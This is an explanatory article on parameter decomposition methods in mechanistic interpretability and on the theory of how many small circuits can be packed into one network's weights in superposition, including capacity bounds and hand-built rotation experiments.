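# Attribution-based parameter decomposition and circuits in superposition

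## Why look for a network's mechanisms in its weights

Parameter decomposition methods split a trained neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into a sum of simpler pieces. They look for a sum in which only a few pieces matter on any one input. These methods are part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms that neural networks learn. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach on toy networks, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a later version to a language model with 67 million weights. A companion theory, circuits in superposition, concerns how many small computations one set of weights can hold.

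### The parts of a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through intermediate lists called activations. A weight matrix is a table of weights used to compute one list from another, where each output number is a weighted sum of the inputs. A ReLU neuron adds a constant called a bias to such a sum, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of weight matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

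Language models are transformers, which keep a running list of activations, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or fragment of a word). Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back. Attention layers move information between token positions through several parallel units called heads. The other layers, called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, each have many neurons between two weight matrices. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the residual stream holds 768 numbers per token and each MLP has 3,072 neurons, so one MLP matrix contains about 2.4 million weights.

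The simplest nonzero matrix is a rank-one matrix, which has the form $u v^\top$ for two nonzero vectors $u$ and $v$. It maps an activation vector $x$ to $u\,(v^\top x)$. The number $v^\top x$ measures how much of direction $v$ is present in $x$, and the output is $u$ scaled by that number. A rank-one matrix therefore reads one direction and writes another, and its output is zero if $x$ has no component along $v$. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, usually in infinitely many ways, and its rank is the smallest number of them needed.

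Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it harder to understand a network one neuron at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Researchers disagree about how much this undermines the neuron as a unit of analysis, and Bushnaq and colleagues themselves cite work that takes a more favourable view of neurons.

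A layer with only two activations shows how the overlap works. Each state of the layer is a point in a plane, and each feature is an arrow in that plane. Two arrows at right angles do not interfere with each other. Five arrows overlap, but toy networks trained to pass five features through two dimensions can learn to point them at the corners of a regular pentagon. A feature's reading is how far the current point lies along its arrow. If the arrows have length one and a single feature is present at full strength, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the two far features' readings are −0.81. The four false readings are interference noise, and ReLU neurons with a bias of −0.31 turn them all into zeros.

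Superposition depends on sparse inputs. If two features 144 degrees apart are present together, each has a readout of 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a readout of 0.62.

### What activation-based methods leave out

The most popular response to superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the network under study. It computes a long list of coefficients $z$, nearly all of them zero, from an activation vector $h$, and rebuilds $h$ as approximately $b + Dz$, where $b$ is a constant vector and the columns of $D$ are learned directions. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many nonzero coefficients. Each learned direction, or latent, is a candidate feature. On the pentagon, an ideal sparse autoencoder would find the five arrows. A transcoder is built similarly, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input,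 so it can replace the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent contributes to the output of several layers.

The main complaint against these methods is that they decompose activations. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey, an author of both decomposition papers above, told the podcaster Daniel Filan that work on parameters focuses on "the computations, rather than the results of the computations". The Apollo Research post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that activations have statistical structure of their own, some of it inherited from the data, so a method that looks only at activations may describe structure that no later layer uses. When a reader objected that the post contained no knockdown argument, one of its authors agreed.

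Transcoders come closer to the computation because they model what a layer does to its input. But they use a wider layer and often a different nonlinearity, and Bushnaq and colleagues argue that such a replacement can represent computations that the original architecture could not. A transcoder may therefore match the layer's outputs by computing them differently. Because of this mismatch, a researcher who understands the transcoder still does not know which of the original weights to change to alter a behaviour, or how the original layer will respond to unfamiliar data.

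*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, concludes that a feature can be useful for steering a model even when the explanation of its mechanism is false. It describes a case from Makelov and colleagues in which editing activations along one direction changed a model's answer as intended. The direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output with a part that affected the output but was normally inactive, so the edit worked through a pathway the model had not been using. Edits to weights could mislead in the same way. The survey also describes experiments in which randomised networks earned aggregate interpretability scores similar to those of trained ones.

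Reconstruction error is easier to measure. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) replaced the activations at one layer of a 70-million-parameter model with their reconstruction. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it chooses among, rose from 25 to 40. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. When its reconstruction replaced a single layer's activations, GPT-4 performed about as well as it would have with a tenth of its training compute. These are early results, and later designs reconstruct activations more accurately. But Braun and colleagues argue that some error is unavoidable for transcoders, because a sum of fixed directions cannot exactly copy a layer that uses a different nonlinearity, no matter how many latents the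 transcoder has. Removing pieces of a model's decomposed weights also hurts its performance, so we need measured comparisons to judge how serious this objection is.

Another problem is feature splitting. A small sparse autoencoder may find one latent for base64, a scheme for writing binary data as text, while a larger one finds separate latents for digits in base64, letters in base64 and so on. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) attributes this to the method, because modelling data as sparse sums of parts inevitably splits a hierarchy of concepts, whether or not the network treats them separately. Braun and colleagues imagine a layer that only applies one linear map, which is a single object when described in terms of weights. A transcoder could describe the same map with ever more, ever narrower latents, each of which adds connections to the latents in neighbouring layers,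 so the description would grow without limit even though the operation is very simple.

Attention layers remain hard to decompose because a single computation may span several heads, and methods designed for MLPs do not carry over easily. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the researchers who extended transcoder-based analysis to attention layers did not find a way to split them into functional units that span heads. Goodfire, where several of the researchers behind the 2026 work are based, describes attention in its *Paper Summary* of that work as one of the field's most persistent bottlenecks.

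Much of this case comes from people who are building the alternative. However, Sharkey also co-wrote the 2023 sparse autoencoder paper, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which reviews the difficulties, has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

### All the weights as one vector

The alternative begins by flattening every weight matrix in the trained network, the target network, into one long list $\theta$. The list is a single point, or vector, in parameter space, which has one dimension per weight. Parameter decomposition writes it as a sum of vectors of the same length,

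$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C .$$

The vectors $P_c$ are parameter components. Ideally, each one corresponds to a mechanism, a part of the weights that carries out one step of the network's computation.

Braun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. They contend that a single vector in parameter space implements this knowledge, even though the weights that encode it may be scattered over many neurons in several layers. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs that require the fact, but one could subtract the vector from the network without changing the output on any other input.

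The pentagon network is small enough to write out. Its first matrix $W$ has two rows and five columns, and the columns $w_1,\dots,w_5$ are the five arrows. $W$ is the sum of five rank-one matrices $w_c e_c^\top$, where $e_c$ is the vector with a 1 in place $c$ and zeros elsewhere, so each piece maps input feature $c$ to arrow $c$. If only the third feature is present, the other four pieces contribute nothing. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, cannot find these five pieces because it produces only as many parts as the matrix's rank, which is two here.

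The output matrix is $W$ with its rows and columns swapped, and its pieces read the overlapping arrows. The four unneeded pieces produce false readings, but one can still remove them because the ReLU neurons would have erased those readings anyway. Whether a piece matters therefore depends on everything downstream of it.

### Deciding which pieces matter

The direct test of whether a component is needed is to ablate it, which means multiplying it by zero, or by some number between zero and one, and running the network again to see whether the output changes. Removing all the supposedly unneeded components at once is too weak a test. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, one could invent a separate component for each training example that gives the right output on that example, then add one leftover component so that the total equals the real weights. Each example would need just one component,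 but the set would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. They therefore require that the unneeded components can be removed in any combination and to any degree without changing the output. A hundred removable components allow more than $10^{30}$ combinations of full removals, so every practical method has to estimate rather than test them all.

Gradient attribution estimates how deleting a component would change a network's output, without a new run for each deletion. It multiplies each of the component's weights by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes slightly, and adds up the products. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the weights. It can fail badly in an attention head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token, where small changes do almost nothing but a full deletion might have a large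 effect.

We also need a measure of how much an output has changed. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the usual measure for comparing the original probabilities $p$ with the altered ones $q$ is the KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$. It is zero when the two are identical. If the original model gives two tokens 50% each and the altered one gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51 (with natural logarithms).

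The same weights can be written as many different sums of components. One way to choose among them is the minimum description length principle, under which the best account of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. Braun and colleagues apply it to the components that a network uses on each input. Suppose there are $C$ components and it takes $\alpha$ bits to record how strongly one of them contributed. Listing every contribution takes $C\alpha$ bits, while listing only the active components takes $\log_2 C$ bits to name each one and $\alpha$ bits for its strength. With 1,024 components, 8-bit strengths and five active components, listing only the active ones reduces the total from 8,192 bits to 90.

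The same accounting says when to merge pieces. Two rank-one pieces that always act together cost 36 bits as separate components in this example, and 26 bits as one component of rank two, because one name serves for both. In general, the cost of an input $x$ is

$$L(x)=\sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x}\Big(\log_2 C+\alpha\sum_{l}\operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big),$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in weight matrix $l$. Short descriptions use few components, and simple ones; the loss functions of attribution-based decomposition are trainable approximations to this cost. The value of $\alpha$ is the researcher's choice, and it matters. At zero, the cheapest answer is one component containing the whole network, and as $\alpha$ grows, everything breaks up into rank-one pieces. What counts as one mechanism therefore depends partly on a setting. Sparse autoencoders also aim at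 short descriptions, but of activations. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that their own target is a proxy as well, since a short list of the weights in use need not be a short account of the computation those weights perform.

### Four reasons for choosing parameter space

Training builds a network by making many small changes to its parameter vector, so Braun and colleagues consider parameter space a natural place to look for mechanisms. They also give four more specific reasons.

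One reason to look for mechanisms in the weights is that parameter space includes both the zero vector, which does nothing, and the full parameter vector $\theta$, which does everything the network does. A mechanism should do part of what the network does, so candidates lie between the two, in the loose sense that they are shorter than $\theta$ and point partly in the same direction.

Another reason to look in the weights is that a mechanism can span parts of many neurons, several attention heads or more than one layer. A parameter vector has an entry for every weight in the network, so a single vector can represent the whole mechanism.

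Parameter space also has room for superposition. A network has far more weights than neurons, and its components can outnumber the neurons they share.

Finally, some representations seem to need more than one dimension. For example, rotating a plane is a single operation on two dimensions. One rank-two component can perform the whole rotation, whereas a dictionary of single directions would have to approximate it case by case.

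All four reasons concern what parameter space can accommodate. For any method to find mechanisms there, the mechanisms must also add up, at least approximately, to the weights. Braun and colleagues call this the assumption of parameter linearity. They found that it held approximately in their toy networks, and they regard it as an open empirical question for larger ones. For networks that compute in superposition, the assumption has some theoretical support, since the known methods for packing many small circuits into one network work by adding the circuits' weights together. Braun and colleagues' measure of simplicity also depends on architecture, because the same computation can count as higher in rank when it is spread over two layers than when it sits in one. Sharkey told Filan that he was undecided whether networks have a true decomposition or only better and worse descriptions.

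## How many small circuits can share one network's weights

If a network's mechanisms add up to its weights, many of them must be able to share the same weights without interfering with one another. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) describes a way to pack many small networks into one large network, provided that any one input needs only a few of them. The number of small networks that fit grows with the large network's weight count rather than its neuron count. Part of the mathematics was wrong, but a corrected version from June 2025 reaches nearly the same conclusion. *Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues, 2019) had already presented a way to store many models in a single set of parameters and retrieve them individually.

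### From storing features to computing with them

The pentagon network only stores features. Computing with overlapping features is harder, because every result has to be accurate enough for the next layer to use.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which one layer computes the logical AND of every pair of its inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. Each ReLU neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two of its inputs are on. Averaging the outputs of the neurons that connect to both A and B shows whether those two inputs are both on. Other active inputs sometimes set off a few of these neurons, but this is rare when few inputs are on, and the averaging reduces its effect. Each AND is therefore spread over many neurons, which it shares with other ANDs.

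Bushnaq and Mendel used the same combination of redundancy and averaging, but replaced the ANDs with small networks that can compute anything. Suppose there are $T$ of these small networks, or circuits, each with $L$ layers of $d$ neurons. The large network also has $L$ layers, with $D$ neurons in each. Superposition is needed only when $Td > D$, because otherwise every circuit can have its own neurons. A circuit is active when it receives a nonzero input. At most $z$ circuits are active on any one input to the large network, where $z$ is much smaller than $T$.

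Our running example uses $D = 1000$ and $d = 10$, which leaves room for 100 circuits side by side. We will try to fit in 400, so that the small circuits' 4,000 neurons share the large network's 1,000, with one circuit active at a time. The formulas below give only orders of magnitude. To calculate numbers from them, we set the unknown constant factors to one and measure errors against a signal of size one.

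### The 2024 construction

Bushnaq and Mendel's large network has a residual stream and MLP layers. The two can have different widths, but the formulas are shorter if both widths are $D$ in the large network and $d$ in the small ones.

Each circuit gets a random $d$-dimensional subspace of the stream, described by a matrix $E_t$ whose $d$ columns are perpendicular and have length one. Circuit $t$'s input $x_t$ enters the stream as $E_t x_t$, and the stream holds the sum of these vectors over all the circuits. To read its input back, the circuit multiplies the stream by $E_t^\top$. This gives $x_t$ plus a small contribution from every other active circuit, because random subspaces of a wide stream are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. These contributions are the first source of interference noise.

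The construction copies each of the circuit's neurons onto several neurons in the large network, because a single randomly chosen neuron would receive conflicting inputs whenever two active circuits shared it. For each circuit, it randomly divides the large network's $D$ neurons into $D/d$ sets of $d$ and connects the circuit to each set with probability $(d/D)\log D$. On average, a circuit is connected to about $\log D$ sets, which is seven out of a hundred in the example. Each connected set holds one copy of every neuron in the circuit.

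The network reads a small neuron's output by averaging its copies. Some copies will have the wrong value because another active circuit is using them, but if few circuits are active, most will have the right one. Bushnaq and Mendel calculate that the error from this averaging vanishes as the network gets wider. The averaged values then pass through the circuit's own output weights, and $E_t$ writes the result back into the circuit's subspace of the stream.

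The weight matrices that do all this are sums over circuits. If $V_t$ is the matrix that copies circuit $t$'s neurons onto large ones and $S_t$ is the number of copies, then

$$W_{\text{in}}=\sum_t V_t\, w^{\text{in}}_t E_t^\top, \qquad W_{\text{out}}=\sum_t \frac{1}{S_t}\, E_t\, w^{\text{out}}_t V_t^\top ,$$

where $w^{\text{in}}_t$ and $w^{\text{out}}_t$ are the circuit's original weights.

The noise at a single large neuron comes mostly from reading the stream. Suppose the activations in an active circuit are of order one. When another circuit reads the stream, each number it gets contains $d$ of these activations, each multiplied by a random factor of about $1/\sqrt{D}$. Random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of their number, and each reading is off by about $\sqrt{d/D}$. The large neuron carries weights from about $T(d/D)\log D$ circuits, and each of these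 misreads each of the $z$ active circuits. The total is

$$\text{noise}\approx\sqrt{\frac{d}{D}}\cdot\sqrt{zT\,\frac{d}{D}\log D}=\frac{d}{D}\sqrt{zT\log D}.$$

The circuits keep working if the noise stays below the maximum they can tolerate, $\epsilon_{\max}$. This requires $D^2$ to be at least about $zTd^2\log D/\epsilon_{\max}^2$, where $D^2$ is the number of weights in one of the large network's matrices and $Td^2$ is the total number in the corresponding matrices of all the small networks. Halving the tolerated noise quadruples the number of weights needed.

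### Why the errors grew from layer to layer

This estimate is sound for one layer. Bushnaq and Mendel extended it to deep networks by induction. They assumed that the stream held the right activations plus a small error and argued that the same would be true after the next layer, but they miscalculated how the error propagates.

The inactive circuits cause the problem because their weights are still part of the sum, even though their activations should be zero. These weights still pass on any noise that is present, so all $T$ circuits transmit noise, not just the $z$ active ones.

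On average, a circuit picks up a fraction $d/D$ of the squared size of an error in any other circuit. If all $T$ circuits carry errors of size $\epsilon$, the squared errors that reach any one of them add up to $T(d/D)\epsilon^2$. Unless something removes the noise, each layer therefore multiplies the error by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{Td}{D}} .$$

Superposition means that $Td$ is larger than $D$, so this factor is always greater than one. In the example it is $\sqrt{4000/1000} = 2$, so the error doubles at every layer. Adding more circuits makes the error grow faster.

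### The corrected construction

The 2025 version drops the residual stream and uses a plain MLP. From the second layer on, its weights are

$$W^l=\sum_t E^l_t\, w^l_t\, U^{l-1}_t ,$$

where $w^l_t$ holds circuit $t$'s own weights. $E^l_t$ now copies each of the circuit's neurons onto $S$ large neurons, and $U^l_t$ recovers each small neuron's value by averaging its copies. The random subspaces of the 2024 version made every circuit overlap slightly with every other. In the corrected version, each circuit uses a small set of neurons, and most pairs of circuits have no neurons in common at a given position.

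An explicit rule divides each large layer into $d$ groups of $D/d$ neurons and assigns the first neuron of every circuit to the first group, the second to the second group, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit, which tend to be active together, therefore never share a large neuron. Within a group, the rule spaces the $S$ copies of a circuit's neuron evenly, choosing the spacings by their prime factors so that two circuits never share more than one large neuron. For example, with three copies, one circuit could use positions 0, 5 and 10 while another uses 0, 7 and 14. The assignment changes at random from layer to layer because the noise would build up faster if the same circuits kept sharing neurons.

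We can now recalculate the leak between two circuits. The chance that they share a large neuron in a given group is about $S^2 d/D$. If they do, the average over $S$ copies picks up $1/S$ of the other circuit's value. The mean squared leak is therefore

$$\frac{S^2 d}{D}\cdot\frac{1}{S^2}=\frac{d}{D},$$

whatever the value of $S$. Extra copies leave the typical error unchanged, but they make the worst case milder. With three copies in the example, 9% of circuit pairs share a neuron in a given group, and the leak is then a third of the signal.

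The flat part of the ReLU, where the output is zero, limits how far errors spread, although the leak is no smaller than before. The construction requires that small errors in an inactive circuit's inputs leave its neurons at zero. A large neuron that only inactive circuits use then outputs exactly zero, so noise can cross the layer only through the neurons of active circuits. With one active circuit and three copies of each of its ten neurons, that is only 30 of the 1,000 large neurons.

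We can follow the noise through the layers. Circuit inputs can go directly where the first layer needs them, so the only error there is the overlap between circuits. An inactive circuit picks up about $\sqrt{zd/D}$ from the active ones, or 0.1 in the example. In the second layer, these misreadings leak back from all the inactive circuits into the active ones, which multiplies them by $\sqrt{Td/D}$. The active circuits' error is now

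$$\sqrt{\frac{Td}{D}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{zd}{D}}=\frac{d}{D}\sqrt{zT},$$

which is 0.2. Meanwhile the ReLUs have erased most of the old noise in the inactive circuits, which pick up only a fresh leak of 0.1. The third layer adds another independent error of 0.2 to the active circuits, and so on. At layer $l$ the error in active circuits is about $\sqrt{l-1}\,(d/D)\sqrt{zT}$, while the error in inactive ones stays at $\sqrt{zd/D}$.

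From the second layer to the fifth, the active circuits' error is therefore 0.2, 0.28, 0.35 and 0.4. If it doubled at each layer, it would be 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, exceeding the signal by the fifth layer. The estimates above already cover the error that arises when noise pushes a neuron's input across zero and wrongly switches the ReLU on or off.

The returning noise first appears in the second layer, so a toy network with a single computing layer does not have it. This matters when designing experiments on the theory.

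### The capacity and its conditions

The average error stays small if $zTd^2/D^2$ is much less than one. For every circuit to work on every permitted input, the largest of a great many random errors must be small too, which multiplies this quantity by a further $z\log T$. The maximum number of circuits is then

$$T_{\max}=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{D^2}{z^2d^2}\right),$$

where the symbol $\tilde O$ means that the formula ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

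This result requires the number of active circuits to be far below $D/d$. It also requires inactive circuits to tolerate noise, though a circuit that does not can be adapted by adding two neurons. The derivation assumes that inactive circuits have activations of exactly zero and that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, but a similar, more complicated construction does not need these two assumptions. The result covers circuits that work in parallel on separate tasks. Bushnaq and Mendel note that one could also chain circuits, with some taking the outputs of others as inputs, but the capacity formula may not carry over directly because the connections between circuits also take up space in the weights.

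Counting the copies leads to the same limit. Each group contains $(D/d)(D/d-1)$ ordered pairs of large neurons. Each circuit uses $S(S-1)$ of them, and no two circuits may use the same pair, so $S$ can be at most about $D/(d\sqrt{T})$. But a circuit that shares neurons with all $z$ active circuits can pick up an error of $z/S$, so $S$ must be well above $z$. $T$ must therefore be well below $D^2/(z^2d^2)$.

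With $D = 1000$ and $d = 10$, the formula gives on the order of 10,000 circuits in the ideal case, compared with 100 side by side. The 10,000 figure is not practical, because even with one circuit active at a time, the noise is as large as the signal in the second layer, and there is room for only one copy of each small neuron. If the circuits can tolerate an error of only 0.1, the same estimate allows 100, which is no more than fit side by side. Superposition has an advantage in wider networks. With $D = 100{,}000$ and circuits of the same size, 10,000 fit side by side, while about a million fit in superposition with an error of 0.1 in the second layer. The constant factors are uncertain, and other designs may do better. *Block structured computation in superposition* reaches $D^2/d^2$ circuits with no error when exactly one circuit is active, using a slightly wider network and two extra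 layers.

The limit for computing in superposition is still far lower than the limit for storing. If the network only had to store the circuits' $d$-dimensional activations in a layer, the limit would be about $\frac{1}{d}e^{D/(8zd)}$. For one active circuit, that is roughly 27,000 when $D = 1000$ and 7 billion when $D = 2000$. The same doubling of width raises the limit for computation only from 10,000 to 40,000.

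### Why weights set the limit, and not neurons

The square of the noise in the second layer is $z\cdot Td^2/D^2$. The circuits have $Td^2$ weights per layer in total and the large network has $D^2$, so the noise depends on the ratio of these two counts. In the example, 10,000 circuits with 100 weights each per layer have a million weights per layer in total, the same as the large network.

Circuits can share neurons because most circuits are inactive on any given input, which leaves their neurons free for others to use. Weights are not freed in this way, because every circuit's weights stay in the matrix on every input. Doubling a network's width doubles its neurons but quadruples its weights, and the number of circuits it can hold grows with the number of weights.

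Bushnaq and Mendel also give a more general argument. Specifying what a circuit does takes some minimum number of bits, and a network can store those bits only in its parameters. The description of the large network therefore cannot be shorter than the combined descriptions of all the small circuits. They expect that a cleverer construction might remove the logarithmic factor, but that no construction could hold more circuit parameters than the large network has.

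Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a similar limit for Boolean tasks. They consider an architecture that can compute any ordered list of $m$ ANDs, with the parameters alone determining which list. The same ANDs can appear in $m!$ orders, and each order needs its own parameter setting. The parameters must therefore hold at least $\log_2(m!)$ bits, which grows like $m\log m$. If the network has a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter, $n$ neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ ANDs. A more careful argument in the paper gives a limit of the same order even if the network makes some mistakes. They also constructed a network that comes close to the limit and makes no mistakes as long as at most a fixed number of inputs are on.

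Shi and colleagues point out that this bound applies to an architecture that must handle every list, not to a single specialised function. One fixed layer can compute all pairwise ANDs of $m$ overlapping inputs with a width that grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$, even though there are about $m^2/2$ of them. This is consistent with the bound because specifying "all pairs" takes very few bits. The parameter count therefore limits how many unrelated circuits a network can hold. Circuits that do similar things can share some weights, which makes it less clear how many circuits to count.

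### Circuits as parameter components

In the corrected construction, the weights of every layer after the first are a sum with one term per circuit. Collecting circuit $t$'s terms from all these layers into one long list gives a vector $P_t$ in parameter space, and the vectors of all the circuits add up to these weights. Parameter decomposition is meant to find this sum, with one parameter component for each circuit. Bushnaq and Mendel suggested that the right optimisation procedure might recover the small networks from the large one's weights, and mentioned that Apollo Research was already trying this. That work became attribution-based parameter decomposition.

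The theory also explains why one could ablate inactive components. If a circuit is off, deleting its vector changes the output only by an amount comparable to the interference noise, though even this small change is a problem for the strictest ablation tests. Inside the network, inactive circuits still add noise to the inputs of hidden neurons, which the ReLUs then filter out. A method that had to reproduce every hidden value would therefore have to reproduce this noise too. Braun and colleagues regard the right balance as an open problem.

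Bushnaq and Mendel conclude from the capacity limit that there is no superposition in parameter space, meaning that a network cannot implement more distinct operations than it has parameters. This sets an upper limit on how many components parameter decomposition should look for.

A network can also hold many components only if each one is small. Circuit $t$'s piece of a weight matrix passes through only $d$ small neurons, so its rank is at most $d$. In the example, its rank is at most 10, while the full matrix can have rank up to 1,000. Circuits 500 neurons wide would have much higher rank, and the formula would allow at most four of them. A circuit can also save space by using only a few layers. Braun and colleagues infer that if a network has many components that do not interfere, those components must be made of low-rank matrices or confined to a small number of layers.

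The theory doesn't require these components to line up with the network's visible parts, such as neurons and layers. In the example with three copies, each neuron in the large network takes part in about 12 circuits, and each neuron in a small network is spread over three neurons in the large one. The construction matches the layers of the small networks to those of the large one only for convenience. A circuit's neurons could be scattered over a range of layers, and someone inspecting one layer might then find what Bushnaq and Mendel call "a lot of half-computed nonsense". A circuit can also work internally in any way that fits within its $d$ neurons, with or without one-dimensional features.

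Circuits may match components less neatly in networks with a residual stream. The 2024 version built its output matrices by adding up a separate read-out for every circuit, which turned out to be very noisy. Real networks may therefore have input matrices that split into one piece per circuit, but output matrices that do not.

### What the theory leaves open about trained networks

These results concern what a set of weights can hold and don't establish whether training produces such weights. Bushnaq and Mendel write that real networks probably do not work exactly like their construction, which they designed to make proofs easy. Circuits may tend to be active together on real data, which could favour a different arrangement. It is also unknown whether real data is sparse in the way that would reward a network for learning many rarely used circuits.

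The corrected construction predicts that each circuit uses only a small share of the neurons, because any neuron that lets a circuit's signal through also lets noise through. It also seems to predict that only a small fraction of neurons are active at once, but this is less robust because it assumes that suppressing noise requires keeping most neurons at zero. It is false for GPT-2, where about 20% of the MLP neurons are active at once. A network can also suppress noise with active neurons. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ is flat both when $x$ is below zero and when $x$ is above one, where both neurons are active.

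Shi and colleagues describe a result that a suitable linear map can recover all pairwise ANDs of the inputs from suitable random one-layer networks. Finding a computation in this way therefore does not show that training put it there or that later layers depend on it.

Direct evidence from trained networks is recent. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that until very recently no toy model had learned to compute in superposition through training rather than having its weights designed by hand. Adler and Shavit are more optimistic. Their construction routes inputs through channels dedicated to particular outputs, and they cite follow-up work in which this technique emerged in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. For language models, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim,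 2026) reports signs of the error correction that computing in superposition should require. Circuits that share weights would need something like this correction, but its presence does not identify the circuits or establish that their weights sum to the network's.

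## Tests of the packing theory in hand-built networks

The capacity formula omits constant factors, so it does not show whether circuits gain anything from sharing weights in a network of ordinary size. One way to test this is to build such a network and set every weight by hand. The builder then knows which circuits the network contains, which is hard to establish after training. For example, one trained toy network seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the network's advantage to an unintended mixing of inputs in the training labels.

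### Rotations that switch on and off

In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) presented the corrected construction and mentioned that coding a small example had exposed some vague assumptions in the mathematics. They published the full test in December 2025.

Each circuit in the test rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own randomly chosen angle, and repeats the rotation at every layer. A plain rotation would not work, because the theory requires inactive circuits to ignore small errors and a rotated error is as large as it was before. Each circuit therefore also carries an on-signal $\alpha$, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it is not. If $r$ is one coordinate of the rotated vector, the circuit computes

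$$\text{ReLU}(r+2\alpha-1)-\alpha .$$

When $\alpha=1$, the result is $r$, because the vectors have length at most one and $r+1$ is never negative. When $\alpha=0$, the result is zero unless $r$ exceeds 1.

The on-signal also has to survive noise. A single neuron computing $\text{ReLU}(2\alpha-1)$ would double any error in an active signal at every layer. The circuits use two neurons instead:

$$\alpha_{\text{next}}=\text{ReLU}(2\alpha-0.5)-\text{ReLU}(2\alpha-1.5).$$

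This is exactly 0 when $\alpha$ is below 0.25 and exactly 1 when it is above 0.75. With two more neurons for the vector, each circuit is four neurons wide.

These circuits violated the theory's assumption that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. The on-signal logic is the same in every circuit, so the interference it causes adds up instead of cancelling. To deal with this, the researchers split each circuit's weights into the average over all circuits and a remainder specific to that circuit. They put the remainders into the large network as before and added the average through a separate matrix, with negative contributions that make the interference between different circuits zero on average. They also noticed that active circuits must not amplify noise, a condition the earlier version had needed but not listed.

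### How many rotations survived

The main test network has 1,000 neurons per layer and holds 557 circuits, 2.2 times the 250 that would fit side by side. Each small neuron has six copies, and with that many, the rule for assigning neurons could place at most 557 circuits without letting any two share more than one large neuron in a group.

The circuits perform five rotations in a row. The researchers ran the network once with each circuit active alone, then 55,700 times with random pairs active and 55,700 times with random triples. The input vectors have length 1, so a circuit whose error reaches length 1 does no better than guessing the average. The table shows how many rotations the circuits completed before reaching that error. Its last column gives the mean squared error that the researchers' formula predicts for active circuits at the fifth rotation.

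| Active circuits | Rotations where the average circuit beats guessing | Rotations where every circuit beats guessing | Predicted error at the fifth rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.91 |

All the predictions are below 1, yet by the fifth rotation the average circuit does no better than guessing. For one active circuit, the predicted mean squared error at rotation $l$ is

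$$(l-1)\,T\left(\frac{d}{D}-\frac{1}{ST}\right)^2 ,$$

where $T$ is the number of circuits, $S$ the number of copies, and $d$ and $D$ the widths of the small and large networks. This is the returning noise from the previous section with a small correction. It adds about 0.0076 per rotation after the first, so the prediction for the fifth is too low by a factor of 30 or more.

The formula fits well while the errors are small. The formula assumes that noise never switches on a neuron that only inactive circuits use. With one active circuit, no more than 24 of the 1,000 neurons should be on. Once noise switches on others, they let more noise through, which switches on still more neurons. The researchers call this runaway process a "seizure" and think it starts in the on-signals of inactive circuits.

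Those signals are vulnerable because circuits share neurons. An inactive circuit that shares a neuron with an active one picks up a sixth of its on-signal, or 0.17, which is below the 0.25 margin. If it shares neurons with two active circuits, it can pick up 0.33, which exceeds the margin. Even with one circuit active, false signals from several inactive circuits can reach the same large neuron in the next layer, since each one serves about 13 circuits.

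The researchers were testing a general method, and circuits designed only for rotations could do better. They also tried a more specialised version, and its results looked similar, with smaller average errors.

### When superposition beats placing circuits side by side

One of the researchers later commented that the framework works when $T(d/D)^2$ is below about 0.004, but that this leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. In the main test, $D/d=250$, so the condition allows $0.004\times250^2=250$ circuits, the same number that fit side by side without superposition. The network with 557 circuits is at 0.0089, more than twice the limit, which is consistent with its errors growing uncontrollably after a few rotations.

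The same condition gives a break-even point for other sizes. Superposition allows up to $0.004\,(D/d)^2$ circuits, while $D/d$ fit side by side. The former is larger only if

$$\frac{D}{d}>\frac{1}{0.004}=250 .$$

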